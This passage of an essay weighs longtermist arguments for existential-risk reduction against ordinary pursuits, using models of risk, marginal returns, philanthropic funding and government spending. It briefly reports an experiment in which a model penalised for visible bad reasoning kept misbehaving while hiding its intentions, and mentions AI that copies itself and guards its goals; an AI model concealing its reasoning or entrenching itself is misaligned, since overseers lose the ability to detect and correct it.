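In the last column, spending on asteroids or pandemics does less good than spending on bednets. Only spending on AI risk does more, and Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for that row. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion, carefully spent, would prevent it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The 0.1% is lower than the estimates of Hinton or Ord, but the 1% is a guess. A reader who doubts that guess, and who also gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds, has little reason to accept strong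 longtermism on these figures. Greaves and MacAskill also stress that the comparison holds for a world that spends very little on such risks, and they aren't sure it would hold if spending were already high.

Greaves and MacAskill also argue from what is best to what people ought to do. Many philosophers think a person may sometimes do less than the best, for instance by spending money on her own projects. Greaves and MacAskill accept this, but argue that such permissions weaken as the stakes rise. If a person can do an enormous amount of good without violating a serious moral prohibition, and would give up only something comparatively minor, then she ought to choose a near-best option. They think that today's most important decisions meet these conditions. They compare this to wartime, when people plausibly lose their ordinary freedom to enjoy luxuries or stay at home with their families.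 They allow that some exceptions may hold whatever the stakes, such as a permission to save one's own child or a ban on torture.

Some philosophers object that a tiny benefit to each of very many people can never add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill answer with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. If he enlists, he makes almost no difference to any other particular person, yet he may still be obliged to do so. The example is good but has a gap, which they acknowledge in a note. A donor who moves money from bednets to reducing asteroid risk may leave identifiable people to die, which the soldier doesn't do by enlisting.

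The argument is aimed at decisions about where to give money and which career to follow. It therefore applies to the number theorist's job, and she would have to ask whether giving up mathematics would be a comparatively minor sacrifice. It has no obvious bearing on how she spends her Friday evening. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise describe the standard case as concerning a small set of risks and a small set of choices, given current spending. How many other choices the case covers, and how much of the world's resources it applies to, are further questions.

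### No room for anything else

Many readers draw the far broader conclusion that, if the future could be unimaginably large, it is hard to justify spending time on any project except protecting it. *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* (2024), a personal blog post, makes this argument and describes the demand as "the total subjugation of all other values". It then lists ten ways to avoid the conclusion and replies to each.

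Several attempts to escape the argument fail because the number of possible future lives is so large that it remains enormous even when divided by a large number. Someone who is 99.999% sure that aliens have already taken most of the universe, making humanity's future smaller than Bostrom supposed, must still count one part in 100,000 of the original total, or 10⁴⁷ of the 10⁵² lives. Someone who objects that nobody can predict the effects of their actions so far ahead would have to believe that she has almost no influence on the future even in expectation, and that no amount of research could give her any.

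Changing the goal doesn't help much either. A hedonist who cares only about her own pleasure might have to devote everything to a tiny chance of living forever. A pessimist who expects the far future to be miserable has just as strong a reason to work on making it less so. The post also considers the idea that friendship and sleep keep people productive, but finds it bleak because it treats friendship as a kind of maintenance. The tenth option is to accept the demand. The post replies that anyone who takes the demand seriously should also take seriously the wish to be free of it, which is honest but isn't much of an argument.

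The post's premises do not fully support its conclusion. An enormous expected value shows that risk reduction is the best use of an hour, but it rules out every other use only if people must always put each hour to its best use. That requirement was premise 5 of the original argument, and neither maxipok nor Greaves and MacAskill's principle includes it. Most of the proposed ways to avoid the conclusion accept the enormous expected value, whereas Thorstad questions whether it is correct.

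### The Simple Model

A high risk of extinction seems to make risk reduction more valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that it usually makes it less valuable, because a species in great danger every century probably doesn't have a long future to protect. He begins with a model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and each century brings the same chance of extinction, *r*. Humanity reaches the end of the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the end of the second with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the centuries it can expect to complete gives the value of the future:

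V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If *r* is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If *r* is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival secures the value of this century and of the future that follows, which together come to v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The value of the cut is therefore

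fr × v/r = fv

The value of a proportional cut therefore does not depend on the level of risk. When *r* is high, the same proportional cut is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, as is halving it from 2% to 1%, and removing it entirely is worth one century. If the cut is instead a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when risk is high. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth one-hundredth as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 0.2%.

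With ten billion people alive, a century of human life still comes to a trillion years of life. Anyone who could cut the risk by a tenth would do immense good, but few people can. Thorstad's example is a cut of one trillionth, which on these numbers is worth one year of one person's life. Lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

The model greatly reduces Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI. With ten billion lives and a 20% risk each century, surviving this century is worth five centuries, or 5 × 10¹⁰ lives, compared with 10¹⁴ in their smallest estimate. Spending $100 on AI safety would then save 0.05 lives instead of 100. That is still twice as good as bednets, so AI safety could remain an excellent cause, but it would be roughly comparable to other excellent causes.

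Even so, a person who must always do the most good still has to miss the Friday concert, because the price of the ticket could have bought bednets. Thorstad points out that if existential risk is high, the view that people should always do what has the best results again faces its older difficulty, which is how much it would require people to give up for today's poor.

The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's earthbound calculation. A billion years is ten million centuries, so for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million. That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 15–20% that many longtermists estimate for this century. Thorstad therefore argues that Bostrom's "sliver" requires a huge reduction in risk, most of which only people in distant centuries could make. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics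 of Existential Risks*, a reply to his paper, illustrates the point with a risk of only 0.001% per thousand years, at which the chance of surviving a billion years is less than 0.005%.

Thorstad also reworked a well-known estimate of what $250 billion spent on preventing biological catastrophes would achieve. One version of the original put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. The original left out every other way humanity might die out and assumed that the programme would lower biological risk in all future centuries. If the total risk is 20% and the programme lowers biological risk only this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Good global health programmes save a year of life for about $100.

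### Better centuries and safer ones

The assumption that every century is equally valuable may be too pessimistic, since later centuries could hold more people living longer and better lives. *High risk, low reward* considers cases where the value of a century *N* centuries from now is proportional to *N*, *N*² or *N*³. Cubic growth might occur if humanity spread through space in all directions at a steady speed. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, with the Simple Model in the first row for comparison.

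| How value grows | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth can make risk reduction astronomically valuable, but only for someone who thinks the risk is already low. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity is unlikely to survive long enough to see most of the benefits of growth. Growth would offset even that risk if each century were at least 25% better than the one before, forever, and the expected value of the future would then be infinite. Thorstad dismisses endless exponential growth as implausible, noting that at 2.1% a year the average income would pass 10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries. He is also wary of assuming larger populations, citing a projection in which birth rates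 settle at 1.66 children per woman and no more than twenty to thirty billion more people are ever born.

A programme that lowered risk in every future century would be worth more than one that lowered it only in this century. If the risk is 20% per century, though, permanently cutting it by a tenth would add only five-ninths of a century's value, while permanently cutting it by nine-tenths would add 45 centuries' value.

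What does rescue the astronomical figures is the *time of perils*, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through this period. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the phrase. He imagined civilizations that suddenly acquire the power to destroy themselves, some of which learn restraint in time while others perish. Suppose the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries at risk *r*, and the risk afterwards is *s* per century. Cutting this century's risk by the fraction *f* is then worth

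fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed *v*. The second covers the safe future. In it, *fr* is the extra chance of surviving this century, (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of then surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, and v(1 − s)/s is the value of the future after them.

Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.0001 (one in ten thousand) per century after that, and we cut the initial risk by one tenth. The first term is 0.1 × (1 − 0.64), or 0.036v. The safe future is worth 9,999v, so the second term is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 9,999v, or about 160v. The same cut was worth 0.1v in the Simple Model, so assuming that the risk falls after two centuries makes the cut about 1,600 times as valuable.

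Small changes to the assumption remove most of this value. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the value of the cut falls from 160v to 27v, and at fifty centuries it is back to 0.1v. If the period lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1%, the cut is worth only 1.6v. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and should do everything possible to survive it. The other must survive a year to be safe, almost certainly won't, and would do better to enjoy the time available.

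### Will the danger pass?

People who fear new technology need a reason to expect that later technology won't be more dangerous. One hope is that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who may grow into virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this short on detail and tries to quantify the gain from unity. If a country with at least 5% of the world's population began to care about everyone on Earth, the number of people it was protecting would rise at most twentyfold. That would be a real gain, but later risk has to fall by much more than a factor of twenty.

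Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument, which Thorstad considers among the best. As societies grow richer, extra consumption adds less to people's lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk may rise for some centuries and then fall towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas the main fears concern technologies such as engineered pathogens and AI. Safety research can also add to the danger, because a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. The model also assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, but each country has an incentive to leave the expense to others. In the online discussion *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one participant suggested that the result depends mainly on the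 assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially, and fast enough.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but natural risks are a small part of the total. Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six from all causes. A pathogen could travel to Mars by spacecraft, and a hostile superintelligence that had conquered Earth could probably defeat a few colonists too. The distances between stars might protect settlements around them, but that is many millennia away.

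Thorstad sets aside a fourth possibility, that advanced AI could end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of something able to manage every other risk. He says in a footnote that it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large gap, since AI accounts for more than half of Ord's estimate of total risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes how such control might last. An AI system could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its current goals against its original ones. Such a system could keep risk low for a very long time, but it could also preserve a tyranny for just as long.

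Defenders of the priority argument can also answer without showing that the danger will probably pass. If the worked example has even a 1% chance of being correct, it contributes 1.6v, sixteen times the Simple Model's figure. A 1% chance that the later risk is one in a million per century contributes about 160v. To bring the value down, Thorstad would have to show that a safe future is extremely unlikely, but his criticisms show only that nobody has made a good case for it. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of his work, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years. That seems right, so the models weaken the priority argument less than their most pessimistic columns suggest.

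This answer is open to objection because it relies on multiplying small probabilities by vast values. Philosophers call it *fanaticism* to prefer an enormous but extremely unlikely gain to a large certain one, however unlikely the enormous gain becomes. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand lives for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one. Most people think it permissible to save the thousand, but it is hard to build a theory that allows this without strange results in other cases. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a series of gambles, each very slightly less likely to pay off than the last but with a much bigger prize. Anyone who won't keep moving to the next gamble must at some point turn down an arbitrarily large increase in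 the prize because of a minute fall in the odds. Greaves and MacAskill add that societies needn't be fanatical to act, since $1 billion spent on reducing AI risk might have a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people wear helmets against smaller risks than that. They are less confident about individuals, since a $10,000 donation might change the odds by only one in ten billion. The number theorist is in a similar position to the donor, because even if the chance of extinction is one in ten, the chance that her own work would prevent it may be tiny.

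### Futures in between

Maxipok would not be a safe rule even if the future were certain to be vast, because it does not account for how good the future will be if humanity survives. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make civilization 5% less valuable for the rest of time. If survival without the world government is worth 100, the expected value of the future is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Following maxipok would still mean choosing the government, because the rule includes the one-point gain from preventing extinction but leaves out the five-point loss in the quality of the future.

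The rule would work if possible futures fell into two clusters, one near-best and the other near-worthless, and all anyone could do was move the world from one to the other. MacAskill and Assadi call this idea Dichotomy. As one reason to believe it, Bostrom suggested that any civilization good enough to survive might gradually find its way to the best form of society. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid hearing the arguments.

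Another possible reason is that value has a ceiling. If a hundred billion people living happily in peace would already be close to the best possible world, most surviving futures might be close to it too. But suffering doesn't seem to have a matching floor, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures would then range from slightly bad to unimaginably bad, and it would matter a great deal which one came about. Combined with a low ceiling, this could even make humanity's survival bad in expectation, which would give little support to maxipok.

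The third defence is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any ordinary use, so a future devoted to anything else would be nearly worthless. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. In its favour, they cite Bertrand Russell, who said he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. But in their informal polls, people generally refuse a 50-50 gamble between death and an endless life of the best possible experiences. They think the defence fails even if the best uses are that good, because different groups may control different parts of space. If a third of those parts are devoted to the best use, the future has about a third of its possible value, and a small change in who controls which parts can make it a little better or worse.

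MacAskill and Assadi think this century is at least as likely to fix some values or institutions permanently as it is to bring extinction. That would weaken the argument for focusing on catastrophe because everything else, including dictatorships and reforms, fades in time. A dictator who holds power for ten years might use that time to secure twenty more, develop advanced AI within those twenty and then stay in power permanently. This is plausible, but it requires someone now to influence arrangements that will last for millions of years, and Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could keep existential risk low for anywhere near that long. The case that institutions could become permanent depends heavily on AI being different from every earlier means of keeping power.

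In place of maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi propose that people concerned with the long term should work on any event if decisions about it could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their examples include the legal rights of digital minds, the division of resources in space, and whether powerful countries stay democratic. In *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the longer paper, they say that this does not make reducing existential risk less valuable in absolute terms. A number theorist who agreed with them would have more causes to weigh against her research than if she worried only about extinction.

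## What one more hour of risk reduction is worth

Even if the number theorist comes to believe that preventing extinction is the most important cause, she should judge her next hour of work on it by its marginal value, which depends on how much other people are already doing. The cause's importance doesn't by itself mean she should spend every hour on it. Food is more important than books, but someone with a full larder and a spare hour does better to read than to buy more rice.

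80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems by their scale, solvability and neglectedness (how few people already work on them). Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem usually make the easiest improvements. A problem can therefore drop in the ranking as more people take it up, even if it remains just as serious.

### A rule for dividing effort

The usual rule in economics for dividing a limited resource is to shift it between uses until the next unit would do equal good in each. If the next hour of risk reduction would do more good than the next hour of mathematics, some mathematicians should switch. As they do, the easy work in risk reduction runs out and the mathematics left undone becomes more valuable. They should stop switching when the next hour would do equal good in either field.

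How soon that happens depends on how quickly returns fall. People often assume that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of total effort adds the same amount of good. If *x* hours of work on a cause produce a total benefit of A ln *x*, where A measures how much the cause matters, the next hour adds about A/*x*. When a field grows from ten million hours of work to twenty million, its total benefit rises, but an additional hour adds half as much as it did before.

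Now suppose society has H hours in all, and that everything other than risk reduction also has logarithmic returns, with weight B. The next hour is worth the same in both uses when

A/x = B/(H − x), which gives x/H = A/(A + B)

If risk reduction matters nine times as much as everything else put together, it should get 90% of the hours. The other 10% should go to everything else, because the fewer hours people spend on music and mathematics, the more good an additional hour does.

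Diminishing returns leave time for the concert only if A is not too much larger than B. If A is a million times B, everything besides risk reduction gets about half a minute a year, and anyone who counts all possible future lives can easily reach a ratio that large. However, the logarithm overstates the value of very large efforts, because it rises without limit, whereas nobody can reduce a one-in-ten chance of extinction by more than ten percentage points.

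The rule also works differently for one person than for a society. In a field that already uses four million hours a year, the number theorist's 2,000 hours hardly change the marginal value, so her last hour does about as much good as her first. If risk reduction is the better use of one of her working hours, it is probably the better use of nearly all of them. Diminishing returns explain why not every mathematician should switch, but that doesn't settle whether she should. If she holds hours back, it has to be because she gets tired, cares about things besides doing the most good, or may not be much use at the work.

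### From hours to lives

An invented example shows how much that last possibility matters. Suppose 2,000 people each work 2,000 hours a year for ten years, or 40 million hours in total, and together cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves 82 million lives in expectation, so the average hour saves about two.

The next hour may do far less than the average hour. If it does a hundredth as much, saving one life takes about 50 hours, or a little over a working week. The table shows other discounts. Its last column gives the donation to antimalarial bednets that would do as much good as the hour, assuming, as Greaves and MacAskill do, that $4,000 saves one life.

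| Value of the next hour, compared with the average | Work needed to save one life | Equivalent donation to bednets per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Half an hour | $8,200 |
| A tenth | 5 hours | $820 |
| A hundredth | 50 hours | $82 |
| A thousandth | 3 months, full-time | $8.20 |
| A ten-thousandth | Nearly 2½ years, full-time | 82 cents |
| A millionth | About 240 years, full-time | Less than a cent |

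These totals exclude everyone not yet born. In the third row, a year of the number theorist's work would still save about 40 people, so the priority argument has some force even without astronomical numbers. Someone who holds a person-affecting view, or who agrees with Thorstad that humanity's future will probably be short, could still find saving 40 people a good reason to change jobs.

But risk reduction also looks less special in the same row, because an hour of it does as much good as earning $82 and giving it away, which some mathematicians could do by moving to finance. The argument has almost no force in the bottom row, where a whole career would have about a one-in-six chance of saving one person, even though extinction is as likely and as terrible as in the top row.

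Crowding alone is unlikely to take her to the bottom of the table. Suppose the total benefit of *x* hours of work is *A* ln(1 + *x*/*k*), where *k* is the number of hours after which one more hour is worth half as much as the first. Even after a thousand times *k* hours, the next hour is worth about a seventh of the average hour. A discount by a factor of a hundred or a million has to come mainly from who does the work and what happens to it afterward.

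### Whether her own hour helps

The number theorist has spent twenty years learning to prove things about primes, and that training may not help anyone control a machine or stop a virus. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, thinks it might. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the foundation's initial grant of $10 million, approved twelve days after the first conversation, to help Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The foundation was judging mathematicians as a group, and the institute had not yet produced anything. Still, the grant gives an individual mathematician a reason to try a project for a few months and see whether she is good at it.

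She doesn't have to do research. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, a guide to the danger of AI systems escaping human control, also suggests journalism, information security, managing an organisation's operations, assisting someone who does important work, and earning money to give away. A poor researcher may be good at one of these. But most of them don't use mathematics, her strongest skill, so she would be starting as a beginner.

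Her contribution also depends on who would have done the job without her. If she takes a post that would otherwise have gone to someone nine-tenths as good, she adds only a tenth of what the post achieves, plus whatever the other candidate does elsewhere. Similarly, another number theorist will gladly take the job she leaves, and somebody else, or by now an AI system, may settle the conjecture. Replaceability therefore lowers both the value of her switching and the loss to mathematics if she goes.

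Some jobs have no suitable second candidate. A recruitment post from May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, reports that when a strong candidate declines an offer from Coefficient Giving, the organization often ends up with one fewer grantmaker. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, or about $15,000 for each hour worked, and without that person the money is usually delayed by another year. If this is right, a suitable person's hours are worth far more than the average.

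Readers of the post were sceptical. One said that organisations repeatedly plead for people, then turn away all of the thousands of very able applicants who respond. The same reader named five groups that could each use another $10 million, and couldn't see why giving it to them required more staff. The post's author answered that some groups were waiting for review and that others could spend more, but not well enough to meet the foundation's standard. The author also said that generalist jobs often suit new graduates. Another reader pointed out that the graduates offered as examples had all been to Harvard or Oxford.

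A field that is short of experienced people can still turn most applicants away. The author concedes that the team can hire only so many beginners before it needs more managers. A beginner takes up a senior person's time, so her first months may slow the work down. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, and thinks there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. It is recruiting, so an applicant should allow for some bias, but it is also backing these statements with large sums. The field's general need for people is weak evidence that it needs the number theorist, and an offer from someone who has read her work and wants her in particular would be much stronger evidence.

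Finally, her work might make things worse. The science writer Alexey Guzey reports in *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky probably did more than anyone to hasten human-level AI. Yudkowsky's warnings drew attention to the technology, inspired Altman to start OpenAI and helped the founder of DeepMind raise money. A commenter on the recruitment post calls a past Coefficient Giving grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Safety methods can also mislead. 80,000 Hours cites an experiment in which OpenAI penalised a model for bad behaviour that showed in its written reasoning. The model continued the behaviour but learned to hide its intentions.

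Even a moderate chance of harm removes most of a project's expected value. A project with a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal damage is worth a tenth as much as one that is sure to help. If the odds are reversed, its expected value is negative, and the number theorist would do more for humanity by going to the concert than by working on the project.

80,000 Hours tells people who doubt that more work would achieve anything that reducing the risk would have to be extremely difficult before it made sense not to try. It also says that if your plane had a one-in-a-hundred chance of crashing, you would want people working to make it safer. That is a good answer to someone who wants society to do nothing, but a passenger who knows nothing about engines can want the engineers to work harder without joining them.

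### How many people and how much money

The example's figure of 2,000 workers is close to the real number, at least for AI. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges. Organisations devoted to AI safety had about 1,100 staff in 2025, but that count leaves out many academics and others who do safety work without calling it that.

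Funding for AI safety is growing faster than the number of people working on it easily could. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed slightly more than in all of 2025. The main donors' entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, last updated on 1 November 2026, add up to roughly $570 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026, with some double counting where one fund gives to another.

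The donors' total leaves out government funding, investment in safety start-ups, and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of how the field's research directions began, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 and that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. So the number theorist would be joining a field that already has people and money. If returns to money are logarithmic, the threefold rise in donations in one year has cut the value of the next donated dollar to about a third. It may also have raised the value of a skilled person's hour, since there is now more money for each person to use.

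Large donors already spread their money across causes, much as the rule recommends. In July, Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder of AI safety, gave $1 billion to GiveWell, which directs money to cost-effective charities, mostly in global health (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, 2026). It evidently doesn't think its concern about catastrophe rules out spending on global health. Both organisations also lowered their standards for funding this year, GiveWell from eight times its benchmark to six, and Coefficient Giving from 2,000 times its own benchmark to 1,000. A donor ought to lower its standards when its money grows faster than the supply of excellent projects.

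### What a government should pay

A government buys thousands of people's hours at once, so it matters much less whether any one person is suited to the work. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask what the United States should spend if it treats catastrophes the way it already treats road accidents and pollution. American agencies estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their chance of dying, and use this to calculate the "value of a statistical life". The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

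They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a 17% chance of one over the next hundred years, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. With fewer than nine billion people alive, a catastrophe of that size would kill at least five in nine people. An American's chance of dying in one during the next ten years is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

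They then put together a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They project that it would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and suppose that it would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. For 330 million Americans, that saves

330,000,000 × 0.001 × 5/9 ≈ 180,000 lives

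At $7 million each, the lives are worth about $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, the present value is $646 billion. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package's benefits exceed its cost even without counting foreigners or later generations. With the higher value of life, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-point cut in risk, which they think more realistic, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

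The result depends almost entirely on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds consistent with what is now known, and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it does seem modest. On their cautious assumptions, though, the benefits no longer cover the cost if the reduction is below about 0.06 points, and it's hard to see how anyone could tell 0.06 from 0.1. Their more generous assumptions leave far more room for error.

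Their AI budget is also already out of date. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, and estimate that spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI was under $100 million a year when they wrote. Donors alone now expect to give nearly twice as much per year as the package allows for AI. The cheapest opportunities in AI may therefore already have been funded, though most of the package's money is for pandemics.

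The same method shows when to stop spending on risk reduction. Shulman and Thornley consider a further measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by another 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious figures, the United States should not pay for it alone. One measure can also reduce the benefit of another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and better monitoring would halve the second. Either one alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but whichever came second would cut it by only a quarter of a point.

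For this reason, they think a government that went much further would gain little extra safety. In their view, a policy built on the overwhelming importance of future generations would raise taxes on the living and cut spending that hardly affects existential risk, including pensions, many kinds of medical care, parks, art, culture and sport. Voters would reject it. Their own package costs about $40 billion a year, roughly 0.14% of American output, and would not require cuts to arts funding.

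### What a whole economy should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reaches much larger figures. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of people. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American's share of a year's output, about $85,000.

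He takes it for granted that someone will build advanced AI, which will carry a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. Until then people divide their income between consumption and reducing that risk. They should spend up to the point where

u′(c) = −δ′(x) βV

Here *c* is consumption, *x* is spending on safety, and u′(*c*) is the value of one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(*x*) is the fall in the chance of extinction that one more dollar of safety buys, and βV is the discounted value of the life people would have ahead of them. This is the allocation rule again, with dollars in place of hours. It can be rearranged to give the ratio of safety spending to consumption as the product of three numbers:

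- the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, for which Jones suggests at least 0.01;
- the risk itself, say 1%;
- the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, about 180.

Multiplied together they give 1.8%, which he treats as a rough lower bound. His full model starts from a 1% risk, half of which no amount of money can remove, and assumes that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest. It puts the best level of spending at 15.8% of output every year for ten years, even if nobody cares about future generations. Changing the assumptions one at a time gives these results:

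| Assumption changed | Best share of output to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's output removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

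Making the spending more effective lowers the best share slightly, because people get most of the available safety with less spending. If spending were only a fifth as effective, or if the baseline risk were 0.1%, the model's best share would be zero. Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

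One percent of American output is about $280 billion, about 150 times what the donors on Manifund's list expect to give worldwide in 2026. So most of these results favour spending far more than people do now. But Jones chose the ranges, and nobody has observed how well money reduces the risk of extinction. On his baseline curve, $400 billion would lower the chance of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume for their package. Their package covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that wide shows how little anyone knows about the most important quantity here, how much spending reduces the risk.

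The model has other weaknesses. Averaging the best answers from millions of simulations doesn't show how much to spend now, because a society has to choose one level of spending without knowing which simulation matches reality. The only alternative to safety spending in the model is consumption, which leaves out cancer research, clean water and other ways to save lives. The model also takes the arrival of AI as given, so it can't show whether slowing down would be cheaper. Finally, it assumes a country could spend trillions without running out of people who know how to use the money, though the largest funder in the field is already short of staff at $1 billion.

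Even the highest figure in the table leaves more than 70% of income for everything else. A society that spent that much would have enormous safety institutes and very high taxes, but people would still go to concerts and prove theorems. It would not need everyone to spend 30% of their week on risk reduction, because some people could work on it full-time while the rest paid for it. A number theorist who is badly suited to the work could do her share by paying the tax, or by donating if there is no such tax.

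### What the careers themselves cost

The opportunity cost of the number theorist's work on the conjecture is whatever she would otherwise have done for humanity's survival. Guzey thinks careers in existential risk have an immense opportunity cost of their own, because they take talented people away from solving real problems. He asks how many diseases these people would have cured and how much great art they would have made. In his account, many of them came across a frightening thought experiment at school or university, built a career on it and are now stuck.

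Someone who leaves medicine for AI safety should count the patients she would have helped as a real loss, but Guzey doesn't estimate how large such losses are. The world has millions of researchers, so a few thousand more would be a small addition. Because of diminishing returns, someone who moves from a crowded field to a small one usually contributes more than she would have by staying, provided that the small field can use her. Guzey's objection is strongest for exceptional people, who would be hard to replace in physics or medicine, and Tsimerman's old colleagues might say the same of him in number theory.

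Guzey also distrusts the incentives. He borrows a remark from the writer Patrick McKenzie that people solve the problems they take on as projects and keep alive the ones they are employed to work on. Someone whose income and reputation depend on a danger has reason to go on believing in it. This is a good reason to be cautious about evidence from people in such careers, but it is a poor argument against the careers themselves, since oncologists also depend on a disease they are trying to defeat, and nobody thinks medicine would improve if they all left. 80,000 Hours similarly expects estimates of the risk to be skewed upward, because people study extinction only if they already think it important. Estimates of how much the field needs another worker should be discounted in the same way.

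He makes an exception for an asteroid that was going to hit the Earth in ten years. He thinks working on that would be "amazing", because it would be a concrete problem that people would deal with before moving on to other things. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because many people who work on AI safety believe they are in roughly that position. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for the possibility that AI transforms the world within the next few years. If they are right about the timing, the number theorist doesn't have to choose between two careers. She could take a few years' leave, as J. L. Austin did when he left philosophy for military intelligence, and then go back to the conjecture.

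## What research is worth when its results come late

If the number theorist takes a few years' leave to work on reducing risk and then returns to her conjecture, her proof will come later. Someone who shares her fears might tell her not to return at all, because the people who would have used her results may be dead by the time she has any.

### The survival discount

Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is the same every year, and call it *h*. A piece of research will bring some benefit *T* years from now. People get the benefit only if humanity survives all *T* years, so its expected value is its full value multiplied by

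(1 − h)ᵀ

This reduction is the *survival discount*. A benefit twenty years away keeps 67% of its value if the risk is 2% a year, and 12% if the risk is 10% a year.

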